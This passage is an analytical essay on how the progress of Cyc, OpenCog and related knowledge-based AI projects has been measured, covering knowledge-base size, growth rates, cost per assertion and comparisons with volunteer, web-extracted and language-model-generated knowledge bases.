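# How the progress of Cyc, OpenCog and similar general-intelligence projects has been measured

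## What the projects set out to build

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and later moved into his own company, Cycorp. It aims to build a program with general intelligence, able to handle the whole range of problems people handle instead of one speciality. Cyc's staff have worked toward this by writing what everybody knows about the everyday world as statements in a logical language that a computer can reason with. OpenCog, an open-source project that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel started with colleagues, has the same goal but a different design. In both projects, people specify much of the machine's knowledge and reasoning explicitly, whereas most AI today comes from machine learning, where a program extracts patterns from data.

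Neither project has reached general intelligence, so judging their progress requires some measure of partial success. The right measures depend on what the builders were trying to do and why they thought it would work.

### Expert systems and their limits

A knowledge-based system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which stores statements in a formal language, and an inference engine, a program that derives new statements from them. The best-known examples of the 1970s were expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to one narrow field. MYCIN helped diagnose blood infections, and DENDRAL did chemical analysis.

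Such programs could do well inside their field and fail absurdly outside it, a weakness researchers call brittleness. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from Cycorp, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) retell the case of a skin-disease program whose user described a 1969 Chevrolet. When the user reported reddish-brown spots on the body, the program diagnosed measles. It had many rules about skin but none stating that inanimate objects do not catch diseases. Another system approved a car loan for an applicant who gave his age as 18 and said he had held his current job for twenty years.

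The other problem was the labour of getting each rule from an expert and writing it in formal language. This slow, costly step became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the project's first published plan, proposed solving both problems with a very large base of general knowledge. People who meet an unexpected situation fall back on common sense and on analogies with remote fields. For example, a doctor who is stuck may think of the disease as an enemy and look for a way to contain it.

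A large knowledge base should also make new entries easier to write. Builders of expert systems already saved time by copying a similar rule and editing it. The closest match among a couple of hundred rules is often not very close, but a much larger base would usually contain a close one, and software could do part of the editing. If the base held a military rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, the program could detect that medicine had no counterpart, propose one, and make most of the substitutions.

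### Why Lenat put knowledge before learning

Lenat had already tried to build programs that learned from a small start. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, looked for interesting mathematical concepts using heuristics, rules of thumb about which ideas to pursue and which results to keep. It began with about 115 concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics, and it reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture. It then stopped producing interesting results. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

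Eurisko, AM's successor, was meant to discover heuristics as well as concepts. Lenat admitted in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, that this had proved much harder than it looked. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics, the changed code often defined another sensible mathematical concept, but the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced rubbish. Lenat therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that small changes would more often produce something meaningful.

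The journalist George Johnson reported that in 1981 Eurisko, with some help from its inventor, Lenat, designed the fleet that won a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. Lenat put his own share of the credit at about 60 percent. But Eurisko ran out of new results too. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had not fulfilled its apparent promise, but credited Lenat with a serious attempt, unusual in the field, to explain and repair the failure of his own program.

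Lenat concluded that people keep having new ideas because they can draw on an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge, and that a machine would need a comparable stock before it could keep learning. Two stalled programs are modest evidence for this. They show that a few hundred heuristics were not enough, but not whether millions of hand-written statements would be.

### The three-stage plan

Cyc's plan followed from that conclusion. In the first stage, people would encode common sense by hand, which Lenat called priming the pump. In the second, the system would use this knowledge to learn by reading and by talking with people. In the third, once it had caught up with what people had already recorded, it would make discoveries by running its own experiments.

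The case for entering common sense by hand first rests on an argument about language. Panton and colleagues compare two sentences in which police arrest protestors. In one, the reason is that "they" feared violence, and in the other, that "they" advocated it. The grammar is identical, but "they" means the police in the first and the protestors in the second, and a reader has to know something about both groups to see this. A program without common sense therefore cannot read properly, so it cannot pick up common sense from books. In *CYC*, a progress report on the project's first decade, Lenat (1995) argued that word statistics would not resolve such cases and that entering the knowledge by hand was the only solution. Language models later made it possible to test the claim about statistics.

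Cyc's hand-written knowledge was meant to cover what an encyclopedia leaves out. Someone who reads that President Lincoln was assassinated also understands that he was not president two months later, and that nobody can assassinate a chair. Cyc's staff looked for such knowledge by going through ordinary text and finding places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse that somebody leads into a barn while "its head" is still wet. "Its" must refer to the horse, but if "head" were changed to "roof", it would refer to the barn. From this example, a staff member would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalize each statement as far as it stayed normally true, producing statements such as that animals have heads and that anything with a head has only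 one.

### From statements to a conclusion

Cyc's statements, or assertions, are written in a language called CycL. An assertion puts the relation first and then the things it relates. The relation `isa` places a thing in a collection, and `genls` places one collection inside a larger one. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) uses CycL to describe Martin Luther's burning of a papal document at Wittenberg in 1520. A simplified part of that example follows.

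```
Fact 1:      (isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)

Fact 2:      (genls SocialGathering Event)

Rule:        (implies
               (and (isa ?THING ?SMALL)
                    (genls ?SMALL ?LARGE))
               (isa ?THING ?LARGE))

Conclusion:  (isa BurningOfPapalBull Event)
```

The terms with question marks are variables. The inference engine replaces `?THING` with the burning, `?SMALL` with social gatherings and `?LARGE` with events. Both conditions of the rule then hold, so the conclusion follows. Everything in the knowledge base about events in general now applies to the burning, without anyone having to enter it separately.

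Small slips in wording can lead the engine to false conclusions. Matuszek and colleagues record that the fire destroyed a copy of the document. If they had written that it destroyed the document itself, the engine could have concluded that the text no longer existed anywhere. CycL also restricts what each relation may connect. The relation `biologicalMother` must connect an animal to a female animal, so the software can reject a statement that somebody gave birth to a prime number.

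### Exceptions and contexts

Most common sense is less clear-cut than membership in a collection. Lenat and Marcus work through an example in which a person watches their daughter take her first step, and the engine must determine whether the person is smiling. The available rules are that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that such an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. The engine assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the assumption is false.

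Every step in that chain is logically valid, but some parents do not love their children and some happy people do not smile. Cyc therefore treats most of its assertions as true by default, with possible exceptions, and its conclusions as arguments that other arguments may defeat. For example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in the essay's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc gives priority to the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks mainly Basque at home.

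An earlier version of Cyc attached a numerical degree of certainty to each assertion. According to Lenat's 1995 report, the team gave this up because the numbers became unmanageable, with dozens of people inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules, and because it was easier to state outright that one assertion was less likely than another.

Cyc divides its knowledge into microtheories, named contexts whose assertions must agree with each other but may disagree with those in other contexts. It can therefore hold both that Dracula is a vampire, which is true in fiction, and that vampires do not exist, which is true in the real world. In a single store these assertions would clash, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Assertions in a microtheory can also share assumptions that are stated only once. For example, the assertion that fluorine is a gas belongs to the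 microtheory for normal physical conditions, so it doesn't have to specify the ordinary temperature and pressure it depends on. When a question clearly belongs to certain microtheories, the engine can save time by ignoring the rest.

### The price of an expressive language

Cyc began with a simpler notation called frames, in which each concept has a list of labelled slots, like a form to fill in. Frames are quick to search, but they are awkward for saying that Austin lies between Dallas and San Antonio, which relates three things at once, or that one government believes another wanted something. They also don't handle "every" and "some" well. Every Swede has a king and a mother, but there is one king and there are millions of mothers, and a program that confuses the two patterns will draw wrong conclusions. The team moved to predicate logic, which distinguishes the two patterns, and extended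 it to allow statements about other statements.

The extra expressiveness made reasoning slow, because a general procedure has far more possibilities to search. Researchers usually solved this by restricting the language, but Cycorp kept the language and stored the knowledge in more than one form. *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction* (Yuret, 1997) explains that one copy of each fact stays in the uniform language in which people write assertions and ask questions. Other copies are stored in data structures that make particular kinds of inference fast, and specialised inference engines work on those.

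To establish whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on outwards. A specialised engine for such relations works out all the chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Another engine is used only to recognise chemical equations that need balancing and pass them to a suitable algorithm. Cyc had 20 specialised engines in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus.

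Cycorp gave up completeness, the guarantee that the system will eventually find every conclusion that follows from its assertions. Lenat acknowledged this trade-off in 1995. For years, Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. In a note to the 2023 essay, Lenat wrote that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. He wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

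By that account the loss hardly mattered in practice, but it complicates any attempt to measure the system. When Cyc fails to answer a question, the knowledge may be missing, or the specialised engines may have failed to reach it in the time allowed. Lenat and Marcus also report that in a new application Cyc sometimes found the right answers far too slowly. The staff then showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote a new engine based on the reply. Good performance in a new field may therefore be partly due to engineering done for that field rather than to general ability.

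### Two other approaches

OpenCog is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design of memory, reasoning and learning parts meant to support general intelligence. Cyc's designers rely on the amount of knowledge in the system, while OpenCog's expect more from combining several reasoning and learning methods that work on one shared memory. When one method gets stuck, another is supposed to help. The project calls this cognitive synergy, the thesis that the methods become powerful only when they assist each other within a single system. A half-built Cyc has assertions to count and query, but if the synergy thesis is right, a half-built OpenCog might show very little of what the finished system could do.

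Machine learning starts from data. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce that error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict text. Most of its knowledge comes from that text and is stored in the adjusted values, so nobody can simply read it as a list of statements. Lenat and Marcus treated this approach and Cyc's as opposites. Cyc can print each step of an argument and the origin of every rule in it, which they considered a decisive advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. They also conceded that the chatbots of 2023 already beat Cyc at conversation, breadth and speed.

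Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) was more critical of machine learning. It said that machine learning finds correlations, not causes, needs large volumes of data, and cannot explain its results. It also criticized one-off models that could not carry over from one business area to another. That described much commercial machine learning reasonably well at the time, but it does not fit the general-purpose language models that followed.

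### Judging an unfinished project

Cyc's founders wrote in their 1985 plan that the system's performance would test whether analogy across a broad stock of knowledge could solve problems, once that stock was large enough. They did not say what the system should be able to do with half as much knowledge. Ten years later Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. He also asked whether Cyc was necessary, or whether users would get just as far with something simpler, and answered that nobody knew and experience would settle it.

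In *Cyc*, a hostile obituary for the project published three decades after that remark, Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. That finding addresses the project's goal directly, but it is a poor measure of progress because it would be the same whether the project were one percent or ninety percent finished. A useful measure has to track something observable long before general intelligence is: assertions entered, money and labour spent, predictions met, gains in a controlled trial, or correct answers on a test that rival systems can also take. It is harder to tell whether an improvement in any of these brings general intelligence closer.

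## Counting what Cyc knows

The simplest measure of a knowledge base is its size, meaning the number of concepts in its ontology (the system of concepts and the relations between them) and the number of assertions about those concepts. Cyc's staff have released such totals since the late 1980s. Lenat's plan also depended on size, so each total can be compared with the size at which he expected learning to take over from hand entry.

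### The published totals

Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) put the knowledge base at about half a million entries. Around 1990, he and his colleague R. V. Guha reported 50,000 concepts and 1 million assertions. Lenat's 1995 report gave about 100,000 concepts and again about 1 million assertions. A 2016 magazine profile, *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, gave 15 million rules. The table adds other published totals, including those for OpenCyc, a partial version that Cycorp released to the public and later withdrew.

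| Date | Knowledge base | Concepts | Assertions | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Cyc | not given | 500,000 "entries" | Cyc's staff only |
| about 1990 | Cyc, before its rewrite | 50,000 | 1 million | Cyc's staff only |
| 1994 | Cyc, after its rewrite | 100,000 | 1 million | Cyc's staff only |
| 2001 | Cyc | not given | 1.5 million | Cycorp only |
| 2002 | OpenCyc, first release | 6,000 | 60,000 | anyone |
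| 2012 | OpenCyc 4.0, last release | 239,000 | 2,093,000 | anyone |
| 2016 | Cyc | not given | 15 million "rules" | Cycorp only |
| 2017 | Cyc | 1.5 million | 24.5 million | Cycorp only |
| 2022 | Cyc | not given | about 30 million | Cycorp only |

The figure of 1 million appears twice because the move to predicate logic, around 1990, forced the team to re-enter knowledge in the new language. Most of the million assertions counted in 1994 were therefore entered after the move. The 1994 count was also narrower, because Lenat included only general assertions that people had written by hand and left out millions more that the software had inferred and stored. Including those would have made the total several times larger.

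The apparent increase of more than 9 million between the 2016 and 2017 figures is far out of line with the rest of the series. Either the magazine printed an old number, or it counted only some of the assertions as "rules".

### How fast it grew

Between 1994 and 2022 the number of assertions in Cyc rose from 1 million to about 30 million. It doubled about every 5.7 years on average, but growth was very uneven.

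| Period | Assertions added per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | 70,000 | 12 years |
| 2001–2017 | 1.4 million | 4 years |
| 2017–2022 | 1.1 million | 17 years |

The last doubling time is uncertain because 30 million is a round number. A true total of 28 million would make it 26 years, and 32 million would make it 13. Still, any projection depends on whether it uses the average or the recent pace. In 2001 Lenat predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person when it reached 100 million assertions. At the average pace, doubling every 5.7 years, it would get there in about 2032. At the recent pace of 1.1 million assertions a year, it would take until the 2080s.

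In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) sketched how the knowledge base should grow. They expected hand-coding to proceed at a fairly constant rate, which might fall a little as related concepts became harder to find in a bigger knowledge base, or rise a little as it became easier to find a similar entry to copy and edit. Learning from text would be slower than hand-coding at first, then overtake it once the system knew enough. Steady growth would therefore suggest that people are still entering knowledge by hand, while lasting acceleration might mean that the system has begun to learn.

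Cyc's growth accelerated after 2001, but its growth rate then levelled off at a little over a million assertions a year. Better tools could also explain the acceleration. Lenat and Marcus describe several, including games that collected knowledge from players and software that flagged apparent contradictions with existing entries. They also write that staff checked every assertion by hand for correctness, generality and the right context before adding it. By Cycorp's own account, people were still in charge of entering knowledge four decades after the project began.

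### Estimates of the finished size

The 1985 plan was to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles. The first ones needed dozens of new frames each, but the planners expected that number to fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand. That implies a finished system of very roughly 50,000 concepts. Two years later Lenat and Feigenbaum put the requirement at just under a million frames, which they described as about all that people know. They cited three estimates near a million, and the 1991 version of their paper had a fourth.

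One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each to get 900,000 concepts. The 1985 plan had the same number of articles but counted only concepts that earlier articles had not supplied. If articles share many of their concepts, 900,000 is too high.

Another estimate came from Electronic Dictionary Research (EDR), a Japanese project with aims similar to Cyc's. It assumed 200,000 words, with one frame per word in each of a few languages. But the English and Japanese words for a horse normally stand for the same concept, and counting only one language would give 200,000 frames.

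Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, supposed that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the time from birth to age 21 at 200,000 hours, which gives 800,000 memories. But 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep. Counting 16 waking hours a day gives about 490,000 memories.

The estimate published in 1991 started from a trillion brain cells. If each cell handles one inference between a pair of concepts, the number of concepts is the square root of a trillion, or a million. In 1987 the same authors had set neuron counts aside, saying that counting neurons and their connections led to much larger numbers and that nobody knew how the brain stores memories in them.

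The agreement among the four results is therefore weaker than it looks. Still, even the lower ones, 200,000 and 490,000, are within a factor of five of a million, which is respectable given that nobody had a good way to answer the question. Cyc had passed the target by 2017, with 1.5 million concepts, and would have been complete by then if the number of concepts were the right measure.

The team also needed a target for assertions, because a concept is only a name until somebody asserts something about it. This target changed much more than the one for concepts.

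| Date | Target | What Cyc would achieve at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | at least 250,000 rules, probably twice as many | completion |
| 1989 | about 50 million entries | learning mostly on its own |
| about 1990 | 10 to 50 percent of common sense | learning mostly on its own |
| 1991 | 10 million facts | the break-even point |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms | a critical mass for further learning |
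| 2001 | 100 million assertions | the knowledge of a typical person |

The break-even point is the size at which Cyc would learn faster by reading than by being taught by hand. The target for 1989 follows from Lenat's expectation that Cyc would grow tenfold twice, from half a million entries to 50 million, before it took over most of its own learning. The percentages from about 1990 accompanied an estimate that the first million assertions covered 0.1 percent of common sense. On that estimate, all of common sense would take a billion assertions, and the threshold would be between 100 million and 500 million, at least ten times the break-even figure reported a year or so later.

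Some of this movement may come from changes in the unit counted. Frames, rules, facts and axioms are different things, and one statement in predicate logic can replace many frame entries. But the 1995 figure is still hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Lenat wrote that year that the plan had been to handcraft a million axioms, the same number the team had just finished entering. In 1989, he had expected to need about 50 times as many entries. In 2016, he told the journalist Will Knight that Cyc was essentially done, though every published total was still far below 100 million.

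### Why the totals mislead

Good work can make a knowledge base smaller. Lenat and Marcus consider how Cyc knows that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. Someone could enter the fact directly, but there are more than 10²⁰ such facts about pairs of individuals. A rule that no moose is a mouse is better, but covering the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing this way takes a rule for each pair:

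```
10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 rules
```

(Counting moose–mouse and mouse–moose as one pair halves the number.) Cyc's staff instead used the standard biological classification and added one rule, under which the engine assumes that two groups share no members unless one lies inside the other. Cyc's total rose by that rule plus the links that place each kind in the classification.

If a team had written out every pair of animal and plant kinds, it would have reached Lenat's figure for the knowledge of a typical person, but its system would have contained only the information that the kinds are different. In 1995, Lenat gave a similar example for about a thousand occupations, where one general assertion replaced a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". He said the team had aimed to build Cyc quickly, not to reach any particular total, and that this usually meant writing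 as few assertions as possible.

Poor design makes a knowledge base larger without adding knowledge. Lenat recalled that the ontology of Japan's EDR project divided everything into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Its builders therefore had to enter each fact about all trees twice, such as their need for water and sunlight.

Pieces of knowledge also differ enormously in value, as Lenat and Feigenbaum's own evidence shows. They described how DENDRAL, an early chemistry program, searched for the structure of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms. The limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidates. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14.7 million, and rules for reading one kind of laboratory measurement cut them to 1.28 million. Basic principles of chemistry then removed only about a sixth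 of those. Rules for interpreting another measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, reduced more than a million candidates to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum judged each set of rules by how far it narrowed the search, which is much more informative than counting its rules.

Many entries do little more than place one concept under another, as did most of the 2 million facts in the last version of OpenCyc. Such entries help organize data, but a program can't use them to work out which way up to hold a cup of coffee. OpenCyc was only a part of Cyc, chosen largely from its most general concepts, so the full system may have had a smaller share of these entries. Lenat and Marcus wrote that almost all of Cyc's tens of millions of assertions were general rules of thumb, because Cyc could look up particular facts in databases or on the internet. But Lenat's examples of rules in 1995 included "Surgeons are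 doctors", which also just places one concept under another, so a knowledge base made up almost entirely of general rules could still be mostly classification.

Later entries may also have served particular customers. In the 2016 interview with Knight, Lenat said that most of what remained to be added belonged to specific fields such as finance or oncology. Cycorp's staff handbook describes a part of the knowledge base that the company kept private, partly because of confidentiality terms in commercial contracts. Rules about one hospital's records or one bank's products may be worth paying for, but they do little to help Cyc understand everyday life. The totals after 2016 do not separate such rules from common-sense knowledge.

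Defenders of Cyc can fairly object that counting stored assertions understates what it knows. Lenat and Marcus estimated that one step of reasoning from the knowledge base could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. For example, Cyc can infer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had without anyone entering that fact. This is an advantage over a list of facts, and it is why Cyc's builders preferred general rules.

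Counting possible conclusions is no better a measure, because a program that knows only the rules of addition can derive an unlimited number of true sums. It also matters whether the engine finds a conclusion when asked for it. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc could answer any of those trillions of trillions of questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop, but finding out how often it does would require testing it on questions its staff had not chosen.

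### How much of common sense Cyc holds

Nobody knows how much of common sense Cyc has captured, and estimates based on the project's own figures vary widely. The 30 million assertions it held in 2022 would be 3 percent of common sense if 1 million were 0.1 percent, or 30 percent if a typical person's knowledge amounts to 100 million assertions. In the 1989 article, Lenat estimated that everybody shares tens of millions of items of knowledge, which would make Cyc more or less complete. But the same article credited a six-year-old child with about a billion.

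There is also no published figure for how much of Cyc is common sense rather than classification or specialist knowledge. The statement that almost all of it consists of general rules does not show how much is common sense, since a rule about tumours or mortgages can be as general as one about cups.

Cyc's staff routinely searched ordinary text for unstated common sense, which suggests a better measure. The percentage of this knowledge already in Cyc would have shown how close Cyc was to complete, regardless of how many assertions it used to express that knowledge. The 1985 plan relied on something similar when it predicted that new articles would need fewer and fewer new frames. In 1989 Lenat reported that the basic concepts had begun to converge and that each new fact took less and less work to enter, but he gave no numbers.

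## Counting money and labour

Dividing the money and working time spent on Cyc by its number of assertions gives a price per assertion. This price can be used to compare Cyc with knowledge bases filled by volunteers, web-reading programs or language models.

### The reported totals

Lenat wrote in 1995 that a person-century of effort had gone into Cyc. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) reported that the project had used an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million by mid-2001. A year later, Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gave 600 person-years and $60 million. The latest totals, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, come from the slides of a conference talk by Lenat (2019).

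The last three pairs of figures each work out to exactly $100,000 per person-year. The 1,400 person-years added after 2002 cost the same on average as the first 600, although US consumer prices rose by about half between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second. Most likely somebody estimated the labour and multiplied it by $100,000, or estimated the spending and divided by $100,000. If so, the dollar figures are not independent evidence for the person-years.

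Staff numbers allow a rough check on the person-year totals. Stephen Reed (2005), a Cycorp engineer, told a mailing list that the company had employed about 50 people since he joined in 1999. Hiltzik counted 65 in 2001, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) counted 54. Adding 1,400 person-years in 17 years would require an average staff of 82. That is possible if Cycorp grew after 2005, but a steady staff of 50 would have added only 850, bringing the total to about 1,450.

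The University of Mannheim lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give 1,000 person-years and $120 million for 2017. The labour figure is probably too low. Going from 600 to 1,000 person-years over 15 years implies an average staff of 27, about half of what Reed described, and reaching 2,000 two years later would have taken a staff of 500. A total of 1,400 to 2,000 person-years by 2019 seems reasonable, but nothing published supports a more exact number.

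### Who paid, and for what

Cyc began inside the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies set up because they feared Japanese competition in computing. Its members included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that in Cyc's first decade, its managers only had to report to MCC once or twice a year. The staff could therefore spend years working on common sense that no customer had asked for.

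That freedom ended when Cycorp left the consortium in the mid-1990s. The company won its first substantial government contract in 1996, and by 2005 about half its revenue came from US government agencies. The rest came from companies, which mostly wanted to search several databases with a single query. Hiltzik lists the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen among the project's investors. MIT Technology Review's *AI Reboots* adds the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

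Cycorp had no debt, and its employees owned all the stock, so no outside shareholder could push it towards quick profits. Its customers still shaped the work. Lenat said in 2005 that "maybe 50 percent" of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Reed said that sponsors' needs determined the tasks, though managers tried hard to choose ones that also served the company's AI goal.

Cycorp built the Terrorism Knowledge Base under a US government contract between 2004 and 2008. It held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Analysts could clearly use this material, but very little of it was common-sense knowledge.

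Commercial customers became more important later. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a new company that was selling applications of Cyc, working with the Cleveland Clinic and talking to banks. Doctors at the clinic could type a request for patients with a certain history, and Cyc would look for candidates for a clinical study. Cyc needed new medical knowledge and a new interface for this. Liu concluded that commercial work had paid for all of Cyc since 2016.

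If Lenat's 50 percent held for the whole period after 1996, roughly $100 million of the $200 million went towards general intelligence. This estimate is rough, since he was speaking loosely and about one period, but it means the headline total overstates spending on the original plan.

### The price of one statement

The standard comparison of costs is Paulheim's *How much is a triple?* (2018). A triple is the simplest kind of stored fact, consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". Paulheim divided the cost of building each knowledge base by the number of statements in it. For Cyc, $120 million divided by 21 million assertions came to $5.71 per assertion.

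The other projects had no comparable accounts, so he had to estimate their costs. Volunteers wrote much of Freebase, a general knowledge base that Google bought in 2010. Paulheim assumed that adding a statement to it took as much work as adding a sentence to Wikipedia. An earlier study had estimated that editors spent 41 million hours on the English Wikipedia up to 2011, when it had about 131 million sentences. He valued their time at the US minimum wage:

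```
41 million hours / 131 million sentences = 0.31 hours per sentence
0.31 hours × $7.25 per hour              = $2.25 per sentence
```

Software built the other three. DBpedia takes facts from the information boxes in Wikipedia articles, YAGO combines Wikipedia with a large electronic dictionary, and NELL is a program that collected facts from web pages for years. Paulheim estimated their costs mainly from the amount of code their developers wrote, arriving at 1.85 cents per statement for DBpedia, 0.83 cents for YAGO and 14.25 cents for NELL.

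These prices cover different things. Cyc's includes its inference engine, language software and customer projects, because Paulheim started from the cost of the whole enterprise. According to Reed, about half of Cycorp's workers were programmers, and the payroll also covered managers, administrators and people who wrote funding proposals. The prices for DBpedia and YAGO leave out the unpaid work of the Wikipedia editors who wrote most of the source material. Correcting for both differences would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

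### Whether Cyc's assertions became cheaper

The same division works for other years. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year and, for 1995, the usual $100,000 per person-year.

| Year | Person-years | Cost | Assertions | Cost per assertion | Minutes per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 | about $10 million | 1 million | $10 | 12 |
| 2001 | 500 | $50 million | 1.4 million | $36 | 43 |
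| 2002 | 600 | $60 million | 1.5 million | $40 | 48 |
| 2017 | 1,000 | $120 million | 21 million | $5.71 | 6 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | $200 million | 25–30 million | $7–8 | 8–10 |

The jump after 1995 probably reflects a change in what was counted. Lenat's person-century went mostly into codifying knowledge, while the later totals seem to cover the whole company. The fall between 2002 and 2017 is too large to explain that way.

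Liu dates the fall in cost differently, estimating about $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. The first figure is hard to reconcile with $60 million for 1.5 million assertions by 2002, which is $40 each. The second depends heavily on a count of 15 million assertions, which Liu dates to 2015 and which doesn't fit the other counts in the series. Even if Cyc did grow from 15 million to 30 million assertions between 2015 and 2022, the total at $0.70 each would be $10.5 million, enough to pay 15 people for seven years.

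At the usual rate of $100,000 a person, a staff of 50 would cost $5 million a year. If Cyc held 24.5 million assertions in 2017, as one count has it, those added between 2001 and 2017 cost about $3.50 each, and those added between 2017 and 2022 about $4.50 each. Using Paulheim's count of 21 million, the costs would be about $4.10 and $2.80. On either count, the cost per assertion fell after 2002, but the figures are too rough to show whether it changed again after 2017.

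The most favourable explanation for Lenat is that the drop came from Cyc beginning to help expand its own knowledge base, as his plan predicted. MIT Technology Review reported in 2005 that Cyc could generate questions for the people teaching it, based on the knowledge it already contained. Liu suggested two other explanations. Business rules that a customer has written down are easier to formalize than common sense that nobody has put into words, and costs fall with practice in most industries. Cycorp has not published costs for different kinds of assertion, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

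The time needed to add an assertion depends heavily on the kind of assertion. Around 1990, Lenat's team estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to work out what people know and to test the result. In the Terrorism Knowledge Base, an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour. At $50 an hour, the rule would cost about $67 and a terrorism assertion as little as 50 cents.

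A specialist who records the date a group was founded fills in a slot that somebody has already designed, and the software suggests how to interpret the entry. Writing a new rule about why people found groups takes more work, because it needs concepts, exceptions and a context. Cyc's average cost per entry could therefore fall a long way just because its staff entered more facts and fewer rules, even if neither became cheaper to enter.

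### Volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied on unpaid members of the public for work that Cyc paid people to do. Visitors to its website typed everyday knowledge as ordinary English sentences, often by completing a template. Singh, Lin and colleagues (2002) reported in *Open Mind Common Sense* that about 9,000 people had contributed some 450,000 statements, an average of about 50 each, after roughly two years.

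Judges rated a sample of the sentences for truth on a five-point scale, and about 90 percent scored 3 or more, which is better than one might expect from an open website. But that threshold is lenient, and Cyc's staff would not have accepted a rule that was only moderately true.

English sentences are also of limited use to an inference engine. In *ConceptNet*, Hugo Liu and Singh (2004) described software that turned the collection into a network of 1.6 million assertions. The network linked short English phrases by about 20 relations, such as what a thing is for or where people usually find it. It was useful for guessing the topic of a text or suggesting related ideas. But a link between "knife" and "cut bread" does not specify whether every knife can cut bread, or what happens when the knife is blunt. Volunteers provided the sentences cheaply because they did not have to translate them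 into formal logic, the step that made Cyc expensive.

### Programs that read the web

NELL did most of its work without volunteers. It started with a few examples of each category, such as cities or sports teams, and found the phrases that tended to surround them on web pages. It then used those phrases to find more members. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, reported that NELL had collected 242,000 beliefs after 67 days, with an estimated accuracy of 74 percent. A wrong entry can lead to bad phrases, which bring in more wrong entries.

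Users of knowledge bases usually want much better accuracy than that. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) attributes part of YAGO's success to its validated accuracy of above 95 percent. Google's Knowledge Vault, a huge collection of facts extracted from the web, never went into production, partly because its accuracy fell short of 99 percent.

### Language models as a source

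A program can also fill a knowledge base by asking a language model questions. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues had an early success with this in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022). They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 some examples of everyday events and their likely causes and effects, and had it write more. Human raters accepted 78.5 percent of the 6.5 million triples it produced.

The team then trained a second, smaller model on about 10,000 human judgements and used it to remove doubtful triples. The strictest setting kept 2.5 million triples, and raters accepted 96.4 percent of them. The existing collection written by people was smaller, and raters accepted only 86.8 percent of its triples. The machine-generated triples recorded roughly the kind of common sense that Lenat wanted.

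GPTKB, a later project led from Dresden, collected facts about named people, places and things instead. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the first run started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The program prompted GPT-4o-mini for triples about Bush, used the model to pick out the names in the answers, prompted it about each of those, and continued for ten rounds. The run collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, for $3,500.

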